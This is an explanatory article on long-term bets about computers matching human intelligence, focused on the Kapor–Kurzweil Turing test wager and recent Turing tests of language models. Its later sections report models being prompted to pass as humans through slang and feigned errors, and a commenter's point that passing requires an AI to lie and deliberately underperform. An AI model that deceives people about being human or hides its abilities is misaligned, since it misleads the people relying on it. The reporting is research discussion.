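# Long-term wagers on when computers will match human intelligence

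## How does a long-term wager on machine intelligence work?

A long-term wager is a bet that falls due years or decades after it is made. For several decades, researchers, entrepreneurs and commentators have made such wagers about computers. One side stakes money that a machine will reach some level of human ability by a named date, and the other side bets against it. The best known dates from 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil put up $10,000 each on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029.

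Scientists were making bets long before there were computers. *Wanna Bet?*, a Wired magazine feature by Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002), traces the practice to 1600, when the astronomer Johannes Kepler bet a rival that he could work out the orbit of Mars in eight days. It took him five years. Physicists later kept betting books. The one at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center held about 60 bets by 2002, but the one at Bell Labs disappeared in 1990, and the earlier bets were lost because nobody had made a copy. Anyone who wants to bet on the state of computing decades from now likewise needs someone to keep the terms and the money, and to still be around to rule on who won.

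### The parts of a wager

In an invented example, Ana, a programmer, thinks machines will soon translate fiction as well as people do, and Ben, a translator, disagrees. Neither can win the argument as it stands, so they have to turn it into a bet with terms clear enough to show who has won. Contributors to the forum LessWrong call this step operationalizing a belief.

Ana and Ben start with the claim, a statement that will turn out either true or false. Ana writes that a computer will translate a new Japanese novel into English so well that professional editors cannot tell the result from a human translation. They then set a deadline of 31 December 2036. The choice of deadline can decide who wins. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, and lost. Commodity prices rose later, and the Long Now Foundation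 acknowledges in *How Warren Buffett Won His Multi-Million Dollar Long Bet* that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in subsequent decades. Ana can win on any day up to the deadline, but Ben has to wait until it passes unless Ana concedes.

Ana takes the yes side and Ben the no side. On Long Bets, a public register of long-term wagers, the person who states the claim is the predictor and the person who bets against it is the challenger. The predictor can be the sceptic about machines, as Kapor is in the register's first entry, *Bet 1* by Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), where the claim is that no computer will have passed the test by 2029.

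The stake is the amount each side could lose. Ana and Ben put up $1,000 each, which makes the odds even. If Ben had put up $3,000 against her $1,000, he would have given her odds of three to one, and she could sensibly have accepted even if she thought she would probably lose. Some writers report one side's money as the stake, and others report the whole pot. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, for example, is listed as $10,000 in Wired and $20,000 on the register.

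Ana and Ben then give their $2,000 to a lawyer, who invests it until 2036, so that neither has to trust the other to pay. Over very long periods, the investment returns can matter more than the original stake. Baer and colleagues describe two researchers on ageing, Jay Olshansky and Steven Austad, who agreed to a $500 million bet on whether anyone then alive would reach 150. Neither man had $500 million, so each put $300 in a trust fund and left it to compound for 150 years. Each fund will reach $500 million only if it grows at about 10% a year throughout.

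The resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide which side has won, and they are the hardest part to write. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that five editors will each read a human and a machine translation of the same chapter and guess which is which, and that Ana wins if at least three guess wrong. Ana could lose under these seemingly fair terms even if her claim is true. If the machine is so good that the editors can only guess, each has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least three are wrong and Ana wins is also exactly 50%.

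They could instead use twenty editors and pass the machine if at least seven guess wrong. A machine that nobody can tell from a person would then fail about 6% of the time. But a weaker machine that fools each editor 30% of the time would pass about 39% of trials, and Ben could fairly object that editors who are right 70% of the time can evidently tell the difference. With five independent attempts, the weaker machine's chance of passing at least once rises to about 92%. So the criteria have to fix the number of judges, the pass mark and the number of tries, none of which Ana's original sentence specified.

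Some bettors let institutions decide the outcome instead of running a trial. In a recent wager that Skeptic magazine announced, its publisher, Michael Shermer, bet the astronomer Avi Loeb that nobody will confirm alien visitation by the end of 2030. Loeb wins only if at least two of three named American scientific bodies affirm such a discovery. This condition is easy to check, but it makes the bet partly about how cautious those bodies are.

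The adjudicator is the person or body that applies the criteria. Ana and Ben choose Carla, a retired editor whom they both trust. An adjudicator may also have to finish writing the rules. For example, Kapor and Kurzweil left the detailed procedures of their test to a future committee (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*).

If no machine has passed by the end of 2036, Carla rules for Ben and the lawyer pays him. But the wager can end early if one side concedes. Suppose that in 2033 Ben reads a machine translation, realises that his side is hopeless and tells the lawyer to pay Ana. According to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the fund manager Ted Seides conceded a real bet in May 2017, months before it was due to end. He had bet the investor Warren Buffett that hedge funds would beat a stock index over ten years.

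### Long Bets

The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs the register on which Buffett and Seides placed that bet. Its co-founder Stewart Brand proposed the idea to the board by email in May 2001, the same day two acquaintances had almost bet on when electric cars would become normal. He imagined that the foundation would hold the money, let it earn interest, and contact both people as the date approached. If they could not settle the matter, they would split the pot. If the foundation could find only one of them, that person would win by default.

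Brand and Kevin Kelly, a founding figure at Wired, opened Long Bets in 2002 with early help from Jeff Bezos of Amazon. (Skeptic gives the year as 2003, but Wired printed the first bets in its May 2002 issue.) In 1995, while interviewing the anti-technology writer Kirkpatrick Sale, Kelly had pulled out a cheque for $1,000 and challenged him to bet on the collapse of civilisation by 2020. The experience convinced Kelly that a public bet forces both sides to refine their thinking. Long Bets reflects this belief by requiring the predictor and the challenger each to publish an argument for why the subject matters and why they expect to be right. By 2013, the Long Now Foundation had ruled on bets on subjects as varied as the Russian software industry, American driving and the way the United States elects presidents (*Long Bets 02013 Update*, 2013).

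A bet begins as a prediction. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, the predictor pays $50 to publish it under a real name. The prediction must concern something of social or scientific importance at least two years away, with no maximum period. Anyone may then challenge it with a counter-argument, but there is no bet until the predictor accepts the challenger, the two agree on a stake and the foundation approves the terms. Each side must put up at least $200, and the predictor's $50 fee counts toward the stake. The minimum stake was $1,000 at the launch in 2002 but had fallen to $200 by 2008, according to *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, a post that year on Kelly's blog, The Technium.

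Bets on Long Bets are always at even odds, and one side wins everything. The foundation argues that this forces bettors to set clear terms, since nobody can claim a partial win. It also prevents two people who think an event is 5% and 40% likely from betting against each other, because at even odds both would bet against the event.

Neither bettor gets the money back. The founders arranged for winnings to go to charity to avoid laws against wagering. Each bettor names a charity at the start and treats the stake as a tax-deductible donation to the foundation. For tax reasons, the foundation cannot legally bind itself to honour the winner's choice, but it has strong reason to do so because it acts in public view. A winner who is still alive can switch to another charity.

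The foundation invests the stakes in a portfolio called the Farsight Fund, takes half of the growth for running costs and leaves the other half to build up for the winning charity. The blogger jefftk (2019) calculated in *Long Term Bets* what this costs over thirty years. Two stakes of $200, growing at 4% a year above inflation of 2%, become $2,297. The foundation's half of the growth is $948, or 41% of the final sum. In return, the bettors get someone to review their wording and settle any dispute. Large bettors can apparently negotiate. Gwern reports that the money in the Buffett bet went into a Treasury bond and then into Buffett's own company, Berkshire Hathaway. It grew from $640,000 to $2.2 million.

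When a bet falls due, if both bettors are alive and agree on who won, their agreement settles it. If they disagree, or if one has died, the foundation decides.

### Private bets, open challenges and prediction markets

Most people who bet on the future don't record their bets in a register. For bets with people he trusts, jefftk just confirms the terms by email, which he calls by far the easiest method. With more money or less trust, both sides can pay into a shared investment account, though one of them could still cheat or vanish. He uses Long Bets where trust is very low. Private bets let the parties choose any odds and keep their winnings, but they depend on both people's memory and honesty. In Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten*, an economics blogger recounts that an opponent wrote to offer him a bottle of wine, which the blogger had won by betting against a nuclear exchange.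 The blogger had forgotten the bet, and remarked that a surprising number of people renege on such debts.

The outcome of a private bet can also depend on its exact wording, which no institution checks beforehand. Sale could win his bet with Kelly only if three disasters converged: a currency collapse, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. In the ruling, which appeared on The Technium, Sale won one of the three outright and another was close to a tie, so Kelly narrowly won the bet.

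An open challenge commits only the person who makes it, so it is not yet a bet, though it is easily mistaken for one. In May 2006 Buffett told some 20,000 shareholders that he would bet anyone $500,000 on the index fund. Nobody came forward until Seides wrote to him in July 2007. If Seides had not written, the offer would have shown little beyond Buffett's confidence. People leave challenges unanswered because they agree with the challenger, but also because they never heard of the offer, distrust the terms or have better uses for the money.

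The same problem exists on Long Bets in the other direction, since a predictor can publish a claim and then turn down every challenger. Jess Riedel complained about this in a comment on Econlib's *A Betting Arena* (2010), adding that some of the standing predictions were almost certainly wrong. In February 2017, Gwern counted 29 bets on the site, finished and unfinished, and about 207 outstanding predictions. Few or none of the predictors he challenged accepted. A published prediction on Long Bets is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than a bet.

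A prediction market lets anyone bet on a question, at a price that moves as people buy and sell. Gwern's *Prediction market* uses a coin toss to explain why the price can serve as a forecast. A share that pays $2 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails is worth $1 on average. People who buy it for 99 cents profit in the long run and people who pay more than $1 lose, so trading pulls the price towards $1. Nobody knows the odds on machine intelligence, so the price there sums up what the traders believe, weighted by how much each is willing to risk. Traders can also sell when they change their minds, which a party to a 27-year bet cannot do. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them.

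Both kinds of site carry questions about the Kapor–Kurzweil bet itself. On Manifold's play-money market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, traders put Kurzweil's chances at 60% in July 2025. On Metaculus, Barnett (2020) posed a similar question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and the forecast stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 forecasters taking part. Some of the gap may come from the three months between the readings, or from the different crowds. The bet can't provide such figures, because the equal stakes showed only roughly that each man thought himself more likely than not to win in 2002, and they don't show whether either has changed his mind since.

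### The Turing test and AGI

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. A judge converses by text with a computer and with a person, the human foil, and tries to tell them apart; the computer passes if it fools the judge. Bettors like the test because conversation can touch on anything. Kurzweil argues that a machine would need fully human-level intelligence to pass a properly designed version, and that no set of tricks would be enough. The design matters because Turing left open how long the judges may talk, how expert they are and how many of them the machine must fool. Armstrong and Sotala summarise Turing's own forecast as a 30% pass rate by 2000. A bet on a pass rate has no winner until somebody sets a pass mark, and Ana and Ben had the same problem with their editors.

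Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The term is loose, so bettors have to decide whether "people" means average adults or the best specialists in each field, which tasks count, and whether a system qualifies if it needs far more time and money than a person to do the same work. Wagers and surveys define the term differently, so two forecasts of AGI may concern different machines. Some bettors instead name a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Others use a similar phrase, such as "human-machine intelligence parity". A Metaculus question on whether this would happen before 2040 stood at 96% in October 2025, and its forecasters were estimating the chance that the question's own written criteria for parity would be met.

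## What is known about the 2008 Rothberg–Koller bet?

According to an unsourced description, Rothberg and Koller made a fifty-year bet in 2008 about computers becoming intelligent, which would make it nearly twice as long as Kapor and Kurzweil's. No published record has been found that confirms the bet or gives its wording, stakes or odds, the sides Rothberg and Koller each took, or any witness or adjudicator.

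The names most likely refer to Jonathan Rothberg, an American entrepreneur who developed fast machines for reading DNA, and Daphne Koller, an Israeli-American computer scientist. By 2008 Rothberg had founded 454 Life Sciences, which helped produce the first published genome of a named individual, the biologist James Watson. Koller taught at Stanford for 18 years, co-founded the online education company Coursera and is the founder and chief executive of the drug discovery company insitro, according to the Broad Institute's *Daphne Koller*. She worked on computational biology as well as AI, and this overlap with Rothberg's field makes a bet between them plausible, though it is not evidence that they made one.

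If Rothberg and Koller had registered a bet on Long Bets, there would be a public record of it. The Long Now Foundation's rules allow two people to bring a bet they have already agreed on to the site, where any visitor can read the discussion of it. No such entry has turned up under their names. Encyclopedia biographies of the two don't mention the bet either, but that means little, because biographers would probably not know about a friendly bet unless somebody had written about it.

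So either the bet was private or the description is mistaken. Private bets can still be well documented. Also in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took $10 from an online commenter called Unknown and promised to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI without taking care to make it friendly to people and the world doesn't end. The terms are still known because the two put them in a public comment.

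Rothberg is now 63 and Koller 58, so if they did make a bet, they could still write down its terms. But after eighteen years, each might sincerely remember wording that favours their own side.

### What Rothberg and Koller have said about human-level AI

Koller's clearest statement comes from about two years after the supposed bet. In *Daphne Koller*, a Daily Maverick profile from around 2010, De Waal asked Koller whether she would see machines achieve full human intelligence in her lifetime. Koller called such predictions "doomed to failure" because more famous and smarter people had made them and been wrong. She would not give a timeline, but said she was "not holding my breath for seeing it in my lifetime".

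Koller will turn 90 in 2058, so the fifty years of the bet may roughly cover the rest of her lifetime. She could still have bet on the machines if she held a different view in 2008 or was offered long odds. If Rothberg had offered her ten to one, for example, she would have needed to think success only about 9% likely to expect to break even.

She declined to guess the date but was more definite about how progress would come. She told de Waal that researchers' attempts to make machines intelligent by feeding them facts by hand were unlikely to succeed. She thought a computer that learned gradually from more and more data was more likely to work. She also said that tasks people find effortless, such as seeing, hearing and understanding language, were among the hardest for computers, although machine learning was starting to make progress on them. AI did later advance mainly by learning from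 data, the approach she had favored.

Others shared her caution. *Pursuing the Next Level of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a New York Times profile of Koller from that May, describes a field recovering from three decades of disappointment. The profile's examples of progress are spam filters, traffic maps and driverless cars built for competitions. *The Future of AI* (2008), an editorial in the May/June issue of IEEE Intelligent Systems, concedes that the quest for intelligence "continues to elude us".

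It is unclear from Koller's later remarks whether she now expects human-level AI by 2058. Soon after founding insitro, she argued in an interview with Martin Ford, published by Packt, that stopping technology is the wrong approach because people with worse intentions may carry on. On a World Economic Forum podcast, she described the current enthusiasm as "another AI hype cycle" but thought the situation was different this time. Her podcast comments suggest she had become more impressed with the field.

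There is even less evidence of Rothberg's views. No public statement has surfaced in which he says when, or whether, computers will match human intelligence. He has put money into AI as a tool. IEEE Spectrum's *Biomedical Entrepreneur Jonathan Rothberg Is Up to Something Again* reports that he raised $100 million for Butterfly Network, a medical imaging company that planned to use deep learning, a technique that trains layered networks of simple computing units on data. He had founded the company in 2011 after hearing a talk by the physicist Max Tegmark, who was becoming fascinated by AI. But an investor can expect software to improve medical scans without expecting computers to match people at everything else.

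### What would count as "computers becoming intelligent"?

Fifty years from 2008 is 2058. Rothberg would turn 95 that April and Koller 90 that August, so one or both may not live that long, and it isn't known whether they planned for that. They could settle much sooner if they agreed that computers had become intelligent, but "intelligent" has at least three plausible meanings here. Koller discussed consciousness and what counts as intelligence in Gigaom's *Voices in AI* (2017), but an interview nine years later can't show which meaning the two had in mind in 2008.

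Rothberg and Koller may have meant that a computer could pass as human in conversation. They would then need a Turing test with rules agreed beforehand. Over fifty years, the most important rule would be a limit on the number of attempts, because even a weak program that can keep trying will probably pass eventually, as in Ana and Ben's bet. If Kurzweil wins his bet with Kapor, Rothberg and Koller could also accept that result and settle almost three decades early. Their bet would continue if Kapor wins, since they would learn only that no computer had passed by the end of 2029.

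Alternatively, "intelligent" could mean that computers do most intellectual work as well as people, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI and just as vague. Suppose the bettors list 100 tasks and take "most" to mean more than half. If a computer matches the average worker at 70 of them but the best specialists at only 30, it is intelligent if "people" means average workers but not if it means specialists, so two honest adjudicators could give opposite rulings.

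Other writers have used very different standards. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever (jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). A computer could do most office work well and still fall far short of that. In a $100,000 challenge prompted by Elon Musk's claims about AI, Marcus (2022) required a system to meet at least three of five conditions, one of which involved watching films and reporting on them accurately.

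Any list of work will also go out of date over fifty years. If the bettors count only the work that people still do in 2058, each task that computers take over drops off the list, so computers could keep failing however much they improve. Using the work people did in 2008 would avoid this but leave out every kind of work that has appeared since.

These details matter only if computers are still near the human level at the deadline, in which case the choice of list could decide who wins. jefftk cites an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors, will start in 2027. If that is even roughly right, computers will probably be so far ahead by 2058 that almost any sensible list would lead to the same result.

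The third possibility is that a computer must understand what it is doing, or be aware of it. Researchers can test understanding to some extent by giving a computer unfamiliar problems and asking it to explain its answers. But a sceptic can accept that every answer is correct and still deny that the computer understands anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for systems that perform well without understanding what they do.

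Liberal.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek review of the book *What Is Intelligence?*, contrasts Dennett's view with that of the book's author, the Google scientist Blaise Agüera y Arcas. Agüera y Arcas argues that AI is real intelligence, because prediction is the basic principle of intelligence in all living things, including bacteria, and may be all that intelligence is. His opponents reply that intelligence comes from an organism's sensory contact with its surroundings, so a computer without such contact would lack intelligence even if it answered every question correctly. Better test scores won't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the scores would prove.

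Awareness is even harder to establish. According to *Banking on the future* (2004), Nova Spivack predicted on Long Bets that no machine will become "truly self-aware", by which he means conscious, by 2050. If a computer fluently described its own feelings in 2049, Spivack could reply that it had learned to do so from human writing, and no generally accepted test exists that would prove him wrong.

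If Rothberg and Koller meant awareness, whoever bet against the computers has a large advantage, because the other person has to prove that a computer is aware, and nobody yet knows how to do that. They could avoid this problem by letting a scientific body decide, as Shermer and Loeb did in their bet on alien visitation. But unless scientists agree on a theory of consciousness by 2058, the members of that body would have to rely mostly on intuition.

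## How will the Kapor–Kurzweil bet on the Turing test be decided?

Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil agreed on their own version of the Turing test to settle their bet. A computer has to chat by text with three judges for two hours each, convince at least two of them that it is human, and seem at least as human as two of the three people competing against it. Kurzweil wins if a computer does this before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. Chatbots have already passed much shorter Turing tests, but those results don't count towards the bet.

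The $20,000 will go to one of the two charities that Kapor and Kurzweil named when they registered the bet. Kapor chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he helped found, and Kurzweil chose the Kurzweil Foundation.

### The rules

Kurzweil wrote the rules in consultation with Kapor. He settled some of the details that Turing had left open and gave the rest to a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and together they pick the third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position. If either man had died or was otherwise unavailable, the foundation would also choose a stand-in to represent the views in that man's 2002 essay.

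The committee appoints three judges and three human foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation, because a judge could identify a friend by their jokes. The judges don't have to know anything about AI, although the committee could choose people who do.

Each judge then interviews each of the four candidates, the computer and the three foils, for two hours. That is eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The candidates all try to seem as human as possible. They may lie, and the computer has to, because it has no childhood to describe.

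After the interviews, each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). For the computer to pass, at least two judges must label it human, and its median rank (the middle of its three ranks) must be at least as high as the median rank of two or more foils.

The votes below are invented. They show how a computer could pass the vote and still fail.

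| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2, human | 2, human | 1, machine | 2 |
| Foil A | 4, human | 3, human | 4, human | 4 |
| Foil B | 3, human | 4, human | 2, human | 3 |
| Foil C | 1, machine | 1, machine | 3, human | 1 |

The computer fools Judges 1 and 2, so it passes the vote. But its median rank of 2 beats only Foil C's, and it needs to at least match two foils, so it fails the ranking and therefore the trial. Foil C, a real person, was so unconvincing that two judges mistook them for the machine. One unconvincing foil can let a computer pass the vote this way, but not the ranking.

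A small change in one judge's ranking could also reverse the result. If Judge 1 had swapped the computer and Foil B, both would have had a median rank of 2, and the computer would have passed. Conversely, the computer could pass the ranking but fail the vote. Judges label each candidate separately, so very suspicious judges could call the computer and two of the foils machines.

Luck would play a large part even if the judges could not tell the computer from a human. Suppose they guess, each ranking the candidates at random and labeling the lowest one a machine. The computer would then pass 56% of trials. Kurzweil required at least three trials in each session of the test but did not specify how many the computer has to pass. In a session of three, it would succeed 92% of the time if it needed at least one pass, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three. The committee will have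 to set the number, and that could easily decide the bet.

The number of sessions matters for the same reason. Kurzweil or any other member of the committee can call a session before 2029 but has to raise the money for it. The foundation can refuse to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. With three sessions, a perfect computer that needed two passes out of three trials would succeed at least once about 93% of the time.

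Kapor and Kurzweil can still change the rules if they both agree, and the committee can do so if either is unavailable. Any change must fix a rule that is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intention. These grounds might let them clarify the number of trials, but neither man could avoid the two-hour interviews just because they had become inconvenient for his side.

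### Eugene Goostman

Kurzweil had an early chance to claim victory in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first computer program to pass the Turing test. It had persuaded 33% of the judges that it was human. As Knibbs reported in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, the conversations lasted five minutes and the pass mark was 30%.

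The organisers took both numbers from Turing's forecast for 2000. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personalised version of the imitation game, distinguishes that forecast from the test itself. In the bet's own vote, a computer must fool two of the three judges.

Kastrenakes reports in *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn't pass* that Goostman also posed as a 13-year-old writing in a second language. Judges who believed this would have forgiven clumsy English and large gaps in its knowledge.

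Kurzweil tried the Goostman chatbot and published the transcript, part of which Business Insider reprinted. The chatbot kept asking where he lived after he had told it. When he asked whether it remembered, it called him a "poor confused cyborg", joked that robots had erased his memory, and asked again where he lived. Kurzweil concluded that an era of "premature announcements" had begun, and he expected a long run of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

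Kurzweil was right not to claim the money, since Goostman had not taken the test specified in the bet. Not claiming it then also makes it harder for him to claim victory now based on another five-minute test, even though chatbots have become far better.

### Tests of large language models

The best evidence so far comes from a series of Turing tests that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people online, who played 1,023 games. In each game, a judge chatted with a person and a computer at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to pick the human.

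The researchers tested two advanced language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, and an older one, GPT-4o. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. Judges who were guessing would have picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, but these judges picked it 23% of the time.

GPT-4.5 did much better than that. Judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. With the same instructions, judges picked LLaMa 56% of the time, about as often as they picked the people it played against. When the researchers told the models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa.

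A rate of 73% is odd, because judges guessing at random would have picked the human half the time. They must have had the wrong idea of what a computer sounds like. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges tended to believe a partner was human if it made small typing errors, didn't know something or answered informally. The model playing the young person did all of this, while some real people presumably wrote carefully and were mistaken for the computer.

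Jones and Bergen added a fifteen-minute test with another 205 people in the version that the journal PNAS published in May 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Judges picked GPT-5, a newer model, as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra ten minutes helped judges spot ELIZA but apparently not LLaMa, whose rate stayed the same. GPT-5's lower figure is harder to interpret because the researchers changed both the model and the time limit.

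Judges in the longer study had fifteen minutes to divide between two partners, or about seven and a half minutes for each. The bet gives a judge two hours with each candidate, sixteen times as long. Jones and Bergen's judges also only had to choose between two partners, whereas the bet's judges have to label and rank four candidates. If GPT-5 still had a 59% chance of fooling each of the bet's judges, it would pass the vote about 63% of the time, but it would also have to pass the ranking.

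Some evidence suggests that the machine is easier to identify when judges have more time. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) ran a three-player game with no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suspects that short time limits explain why models passed in other researchers' tests. But Temtsin used GPT-4, which is older than the models that did well in San Diego. GPT-4 had also done less well than those models in an earlier test by Jones and Bergen, where judges took it for human in at most 49.7% of games. They took real people for human in only 66%.

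Very short tests are not always easy for the machine either. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players paired with a bot recognised it 60% of the time. Each player talked to one partner rather than comparing two, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the San Diego results.

Researchers in Helsinki ran a Turing test with ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026, entirely in Finnish, and reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) that the model passed. Each participant acted as judge and respondent at the same time, and judges had to ask at least three rounds of questions before deciding. Finnish has far fewer speakers than English, so the result suggests that models can imitate people even in languages where they have less text to learn from.

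The Finnish judges were also familiar with chatbots, as 83% of them used language models at least once a month. Kurzweil's rules for the bet exclude any judge or foil whose intelligence a machine has "enhanced", including through the use of an external computer. Taken literally, this would exclude most of the people the committee might want. A sensible committee would probably just ban outside help during the test.

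In the largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures and estimating colours. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, and describe the gap between people and AI as narrowing, not closed. A computer in the bet faces only the conversation task, but for much longer.

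No published test appears to have used two-hour interviews, or to have compared expert judges with ordinary ones under rules like the bet's. Dolan mentions expert judges as a subject for future research. An expert might be much better at spotting a machine than a student making small talk. With two hours, a judge could return to a story from the first ten minutes and check whether the details still match, or teach the candidate an unfamiliar game and see how it learns. It is not known whether current models would pass as human under such questioning.

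### Kapor's and Kurzweil's arguments, 24 years later

In an essay published with the bet, Kapor argued that a computer can't talk convincingly about human life without having lived one. People have bodies, senses and feelings, and they never write down most of what they learn from them. A computer that learned from scanned books would lack this knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the computer by asking about human experience. Kapor accepted that a machine might win the quiz show Jeopardy!, as IBM's Watson did in 2011, because winning depends mainly on recalling facts.

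Large language models are a good test of this argument because they learn mostly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, which is very close to the book learning Kapor dismissed. Most of the judges in San Diego asked about topics he would have recommended, such as daily life, opinions and feelings. But Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify the machine. People have evidently written enough about having a body for a computer to imitate someone who has one, at least for 15 minutes.

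Kapor could reply that these judges were neither experts nor determined to expose the machine, and that a two-hour test would be harder to pass. The students did slightly better than the people recruited online. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that this was because they could question each other about the campus and other things they had in common. This helps Kapor less than it seems to, because a person from another city would also fail questions about the campus, despite having a body and a lifetime of experience.

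Kurzweil's case rested on exponential growth in computing. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs about 200 operations a second. This comes to 20 million billion operations a second, and he predicted that ordinary silicon chips would reach that speed before 2020. His prediction came true in 2013, when China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer ran at about 34 million billion operations a second, though his estimate for the brain may be badly wrong.

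He was less accurate about the software. He expected engineers to work out how each region of the brain functions and then build machines on the same principles. He thought they would probably be able to send scanners the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries within 20 to 25 years to map its connections. That period ends in 2027, and doctors still have no such scanners. The models that did well in San Diego use artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, but their developers did not copy them from brain scans.

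Kurzweil expected computers to read all of human literature, but only after they had mastered basic language. Language models instead learned language by reading. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that computers would have real or virtual bodies and would learn by dealing with people. Both men therefore believed that a computer would need much more than text, but in the short tests, at least, computers have needed less than either man expected.

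The short tests also cast doubt on Kurzweil's claim that a machine could never pass a properly designed test through tricks alone. GPT-4.5 passed when instructed to play a character but failed with plainer instructions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on AI and games, recounts that in 1991 a "mindless program" won the first Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, partly by imitating human typing errors. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is, because computers can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

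Kurzweil can fairly say that a five-minute test is not properly designed. Tricks such as slang and typing errors might well fail to fool judges for two hours. But the rules contain no separate measure of intelligence, so if a computer gets through all the interviews using only tricks, Kurzweil still wins.

### Will anyone build a computer to pass?

Some traders doubt that anyone will ever enter a suitable computer. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one user argues that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. Companies mostly sell AI systems as honest and capable assistants, but to pass the test, a computer has to deny that it is one and hide how much it knows. If a judge asks it to multiply two ten-digit numbers, for instance, it has to answer slowly or get the answer wrong.

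A developer would also gain little prestige by passing the test. Researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement by the Cambridge research centre CHIA about a new article in *Science*. The prize is no incentive either, since it goes to charity and is tiny compared with an AI company's budget.

But special training may not be needed. Jones and Bergen gave their models written instructions, and Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy" to make them indistinguishable from people this way. This argument is strong for short conversations but weaker for two-hour interviews, where a model would have to keep up one false life story. Nobody has published a test of whether instructions alone would be enough for interviews that long.

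Kurzweil also doesn't need the large companies to take part. Under the rules, whoever calls for a session selects or provides the computer. Meta has released LLaMa-3.1 for anyone to download, so a small team could retrain it to pose as a person without Meta's involvement. Kurzweil needs only one such team in the next three years, and the bet is famous enough that he could probably find one. The objection therefore seems to lower his chances only somewhat.

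The bet could also end without a test. The same Manifold user suggests that Kapor might concede if he believed AI was smart enough to pass, even if nobody had trained an AI to do it. Kurzweil might also concede because no suitable computer existed. A concession from Kapor would be generous, since he could wait for 2029 and win if no computer passed.

Kurzweil's own essay supports the view that Kapor could win within the spirit of the bet even if the computer failed only because it was obviously too clever to be human. Others have suggested that such a win would betray that spirit. But Kurzweil wrote in 2002 that an AI would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because inventing a convincing life is harder than remembering a real one. He added, "And that's what I'm betting on," so he knew about the handicap and accepted it.

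### The state of the bet

An April 2026 copy of the Long Bets entry still lists the bet as running. There is no sign that either man has conceded, or that anyone has appointed the committee or held a session. The result of another Turing test can't settle the bet, because the rules refer only to the bet's own test. One of Manifold's markets on the bet therefore depends only on the Long Now Foundation's announcement of the winner.

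Traders on Manifold's main market are almost evenly split on whether AI will pass the bet's test by the end of 2029. Manifold's figures put the chance at 58% in April 2025. It had fallen to 52% by November 2025, according to a list of related markets on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. In June 2026, after 985 people had traded, it was 54%, according to Reeves's *Manifold Creator* page, the profile of the user who set up the market.

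AI systems improved a great deal over those fourteen months, but the price hardly moved. If traders had mainly doubted that computers would be good enough, the price should have risen. They may be more worried about whether the foundation will hold the test, how strict the committee will be and whether anyone will enter a computer that will lie. But Manifold uses play money, so its traders have little reason to correct a price that is slightly wrong.

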